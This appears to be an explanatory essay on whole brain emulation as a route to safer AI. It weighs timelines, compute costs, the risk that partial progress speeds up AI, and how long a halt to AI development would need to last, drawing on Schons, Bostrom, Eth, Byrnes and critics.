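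Fewer than 500 people in the world work specifically on brain emulation, and the memo's author puts its funding in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. Spending on the scale of AI's would make emulation arrive sooner, but the author doubts that anyone will provide it before human-level AI arrives. Schons himself took up the subject mainly in the hope that emulation would make AI safer. He is now less sure that it would, given how fast AI has moved.

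### What advanced AI could speed up

AI could also help people make emulations. Suppose it speeds up a share f of the work s times and leaves the rest as slow as before. The whole project then goes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. If AI did 80 per cent of the work instantly, the project would go only five times as fast, and the 22 years to 2048 would shrink to a little over four. Schons expects something like this, because AI can't hurry the chemistry of preparing tissue.

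The memo discusses how long those steps would take if human-level AI arrived tomorrow and far more capable AI soon followed. Tracing and proofreading neurons would cost almost nothing. AI could also design the experiments, but people or robots would still have to carry them out.

The update rules would probably take longest to find. Researchers would grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, wait for a set time, then preserve them and measure what had changed inside. The measurement kills the neuron, so each one can be measured at only one moment. Neurons need one to three months to mature, and researchers would need at least two batches, one to work out the rules and another to check them. Nobody knows how many measurements this would take. A million would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

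The alternative is to simulate the chemistry of a synapse molecule by molecule. This currently costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement. However, AI might find much cheaper ways to run the simulation, whereas it can't make a neuron mature faster.

| Step after human-level AI | What keeps it slow | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding how neurons respond and change | Neurons take months to mature | 3–12 months |
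| Testing the method on a mouse | The team must scan a brain, run the model and compare its behaviour | 2–4 months |
| Scanning a person | Preserving, staining and expanding tissue takes weeks | 2–4 months |

The steps have to happen largely in this order, so the times add up to between seven and 20 months. The memo's total is about six months at best and easily more than 12, although its summary says "several years". Several years seems more realistic. If the mouse emulation fails, the team has to find the fault and scan another mouse, and a cautious team would try a monkey before a person. Learning faults that develop slowly also take a long time to detect, because an emulation running at normal speed has to run for a year before the team can see how it behaves after a year.

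The estimate also assumes that somebody spends about $10 billion on equipment so that thousands of microscopes can work at once. Money and AI together would have to remove about 95 per cent of the delay to cut Schons's 22 years to one year.

### Slow computers and stored scans

How dangerous emulation is may depend on which of the technologies it requires comes last. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because computers would be slower and its effects more gradual.

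The memo estimates the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2026 as equivalent to 40 million H100s. At 20,000 H100s per emulation, the whole stock could run 2,000 emulations, and 1 per cent of it could run 20. If someone made the first emulation today, governments would therefore probably have years to decide who may copy a person, or who owns the copy's work, before emulations became common.

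If emulations first arrive in 2048, there might be no delay before they are cheaper than almost any human worker. An hour of emulation will fall from $40,000 to about 23 cents by then if its price drops as fast as chips' arithmetic has improved. If the price drops only as fast as memory has improved, an hour will still cost about as much as an hour of a senior professional's work. The argument for starting early therefore depends a good deal on whether arithmetic or memory limits the simulation.

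The argument was easier to act on when computers looked likely to be ready last. In *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, Schons says the main barrier to better models is now a shortage of data for setting their parameters, rather than hardware or algorithms. While researchers collect these data, computers keep improving, which makes it more likely that the first emulations will arrive in large numbers.

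Eckersley and Sandberg also thought it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. Suppose scanners are ready ten years before the cell models. Laboratories could scan hundreds of people and store the files, and all of these people could be among the first emulations once the models were finished. If scanning came last instead, nearly all the early emulations might be copies of whoever was scanned first. Sandberg mentions this danger in his 2014 model, where late scanning can make a few brains the templates for a great many emulations. A varied group is presumably safer because no one person's faults or loyalties would dominate it.

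Eckersley and Sandberg considered this prediction weaker and more dependent on the scenario, and it also conflicts with their first one. If brains are scanned early and understood late, neuroscience is the last technology to arrive, which in Sandberg's model can mean little warning and many emulations at once. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* treats abrupt progress as more likely for AI than for emulation. In *Superintelligence 27 pathways and enablers*, notes for a group reading the book, the writer doubts that emulation would bring slower change. A brain model that is almost right might produce only seizures, and one more correction might turn it into a person.

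The risk also depends on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg expected emulation to be comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their machines. If processing time is easy to steal, they thought emulation would be more likely to upset the balance of power between countries, since a thief could run stolen minds on stolen computers. They thought publishing the technology would make emulation safer if computers can be secured, and perhaps more dangerous if they can't. They leaned towards openness, which is harder to defend now that AI models have attacked real people's computers.

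### Bostrom's ranking and Eth's reply

Bostrom ranked the routes partly by how much their builders would have to understand. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he preferred AI worked out from first principles to brain-like AI, comparing the first to working out the answers in an exam and the second to copying a classmate's. He disliked any method that used large amounts of computing in place of insight. He found it most attractive to make people more intelligent first, for example by genetic engineering.

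He expected emulation to need very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough. He worried that researchers would probably be able to make a cruder, distorted human-like mind before they could copy a person accurately. Even earlier, he thought, their efforts would probably "spill over into neuromorphic AI".

In Eth's summary of Bostrom's book, brain-like AI ranks last because it would be nearly as untidy as a brain but would lack the compassion that a copied person might have. Bostrom seemed undecided at first between emulation and AI built from scratch, but later implied that he preferred AI. He expected AI to eventually become more powerful than any emulation, so people would have to survive its arrival whatever they built first. If emulation came first, they would face two dangerous changes instead of one.

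Eth accepts that there may be two changes but thinks emulations would make the later one safer. Let e be the risk of catastrophe when emulation arrives, a the risk when people build advanced AI by themselves, and b the risk when emulations help them. Emulation first is safer if

(1 − e)(1 − b) > 1 − a

With invented figures of 5 per cent for e and 20 per cent for a, the emulations would have to reduce the risk from AI to below about 16 per cent. If they halved it to 10 per cent, the total risk would be 14.5 per cent.

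Bostrom worried that a programme to make emulations might produce brain-like AI first, as a by-product. If brain-like AI carries a 40 per cent risk, then on the same figures the programme does more harm than good once the chance of producing it first exceeds about 22 per cent. Eth recognised the problem and favoured speeding up emulation only if this didn't make brain-like AI more likely to come first.

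He had several reasons for expecting emulations to help. People would probably choose to copy someone unusually clever and ethical. Emulations could think faster than the rest of us, so they could give an AI much more feedback about human values in the same time. People would also have a better chance of stopping a dangerous emulation, since the brain's messy design would make it hard to improve quickly.

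The speed advantage now looks doubtful, because the first emulations may run at about the speed of a living brain. Eth also recognized that commercial pressure could undermine the careful selection of people to copy. In the economy Hanson describes in *The Age of Em*, employers copy whoever is most profitable, and fierce competition might tempt them to neglect safety when building AI.

Eth recommended developing the tiny probes that he thinks emulation requires, to keep brain-like AI from coming first. People who build brain-like AI may not need these probes, because they can substitute their own designs for what they don't understand, so better probes would help emulation more. The probes would also help brain-like AI catch up with AI built from scratch, but he expected that race to be less close, so the probes would be less likely to change which came first.

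Neither ranking quite fits today's trained AI, which is closer to the methods Bostrom disliked than to the one he preferred. Eth worried about how to specify values such as fairness to a machine, but language models can already describe such values, and the harder problem is getting the models to act on them.

### The danger of partial success

Other critics accept that a finished emulation would be very valuable but oppose research towards one. One argues on LessWrong that nearly everything short of success would be harmful. Before a project could run a person, it would have good models of some cells, then some circuits, then perhaps a mouse. At each stage, AI developers could use whatever worked to make AI more capable.

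The makers of an accurate mouse emulation might want to move on to a monkey and then a person, but somebody else could enlarge the emulated cortex many times and train it like a neural network. The result might be very intelligent without having anything like human values. The critic also notes that teams short of data will be tempted to fill the gaps with machine learning. That can make a partial copy work better without making it more human, and it would show AI developers how to do the same.

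The critic doubts that secrecy would solve the problem, because so large a project would be hard to run for years without leaks. Avoiding research into how the brain works wouldn't help either, since a team that can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of one. The team could leave out the rules for learning, which are perhaps the most dangerous part, but the critic expects the resulting frozen emulation to be about as useful as the language models we already have.

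One reader objected that AI companies are making rapid progress without help from neuroscience, so a few ideas from the brain will hardly matter unless governments stop those companies. The critic replied that people want emulations because they expect a human mind to have abilities that AI still lacks. If they are right, a partial copy might give AI those abilities.

This reply becomes weaker as AI improves, because a piece of a brain adds little once AI can do everything a brain can. But a whole emulation might still be worth having for its motives, even if it is no smarter than AI.

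### Byrnes's exception and the one-day estimate

Byrnes agrees that a project to emulate humans is probably harmful by default, but he makes an exception for mapping the brain's connections. He thinks the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, and that understanding this algorithm is the dangerous part. Neuroscientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex. A map of the whole brain would show the cortex at one moment and add little to what is known about how it learns.

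The map would be more useful for other regions, including the hypothalamus, where thousands of small groups of neurons produce innate drives. Some groups track loneliness, and others may contribute to compassion. Byrnes estimates that researchers carefully describe about ten of these groups a year. At that rate, describing 2,000 would take two centuries. A map would help researchers choose which to study first. Byrnes hopes the results would show how to give an AI good motives. He also thinks publishing them would hardly speed up AI development, because developers can build powerful AI without them.

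The critic is not persuaded, because researchers have often said that their work would improve safety much more than AI's abilities, and they have often been wrong. The critic also suspects that work safe enough to publish avoids the hardest questions about how intelligence and values fit together. Byrnes answers that people should demand a lot of safety in return for any acceleration, but should still judge each project on its merits.

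The memo's author tries to put a number on the acceleration. If neuroscience accounts for a share n of AI progress, and a project costs I dollars when the world spends S dollars a year on relevant neuroscience, the project brings advanced AI forward by roughly

365 × n × I/S

days. The author takes n as 3 per cent, because neuroscience inspired the first neural networks but contributed little to the advances of the past 15 years. An investment of $100 million is about 7 per cent of a year's relevant spending, which gives 0.8 days. The highest estimate is four days.

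This is reassuring about a small grant, but less so about the whole programme. If the effect grew in proportion to spending, $30 billion for a human emulation would bring AI forward by about 230 days. The critic would also reject the 3 per cent. Neuroscience may have given AI little so far because nobody has managed to extract much from the brain, and a successful emulation project would change that. The author allows for a 20 per cent chance per decade of a sudden discovery that saves five years, but considers this a generous assumption. Past contributions can't settle the question, since no past project came close to copying a brain.

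### A long halt to AI

Emulation would have the best chance of making a difference if governments halted AI development and kept it halted. How long the halt would have to last depends on when it began. If it began once human-level AI existed and could help, emulation might take a year or two. If it began now, people would have to do most of the work themselves, and the halt would have to last more than 20 years, going by Schons's dates.

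Suppose a halt lasts L years on average and is equally likely to collapse at any time. The chance that it survives for T years is

e^(−T/L)

If L is five years, a halt has an 82 per cent chance of lasting one year but only about a 1 per cent chance of lasting 22. A halt that starts early enough to prevent human-level AI would therefore need to last far longer than one that starts after human-level AI arrives.

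The memo gives a 10 per cent chance that copies of trusted people would improve safety in a way that nothing cheaper could, and a 10 per cent chance that, if so, world politics would permit a halt, which makes a 1 per cent chance of both. Spending $100 million beforehand would bring emulation forward by only about nine days, because most of the work would have to wait for advanced AI. Even on the most favourable assumption about how long the halt lasts, the chance that it would collapse during those nine days is less than 1 per cent. The memo concludes that early spending is probably not worthwhile. These probabilities are guesses, and putting both of the first two at 50 per cent would raise the combined chance from 1 to 25 per cent, but the spending would still bring emulation forward by only about nine days.

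Byrnes thinks an indefinite halt is extremely unlikely. It would have to cover basic research by people who test small models and publish the results, and no country tries to police such work. He recalls that the United States once put export controls on an algorithm, but they failed to stop its spread and a court found them unconstitutional. The critic of emulation research is more hopeful, and thinks that treaties, professional norms and social stigma could delay advanced AI considerably, but not forever.

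They also disagree with some of emulation's supporters about what people should do during a halt. One supporter argues that emulation would then be the safest way forward, because researchers can check an emulated mouse against a real one but would have to wait years to learn whether an attempt to raise human intelligence had worked. A critic replies that emulation research is itself AI research, so it could produce the systems the halt was meant to prevent. On that view, governments would have to restrict emulation too, at least until somebody found a way to copy a whole person without first giving AI developers parts they could use.
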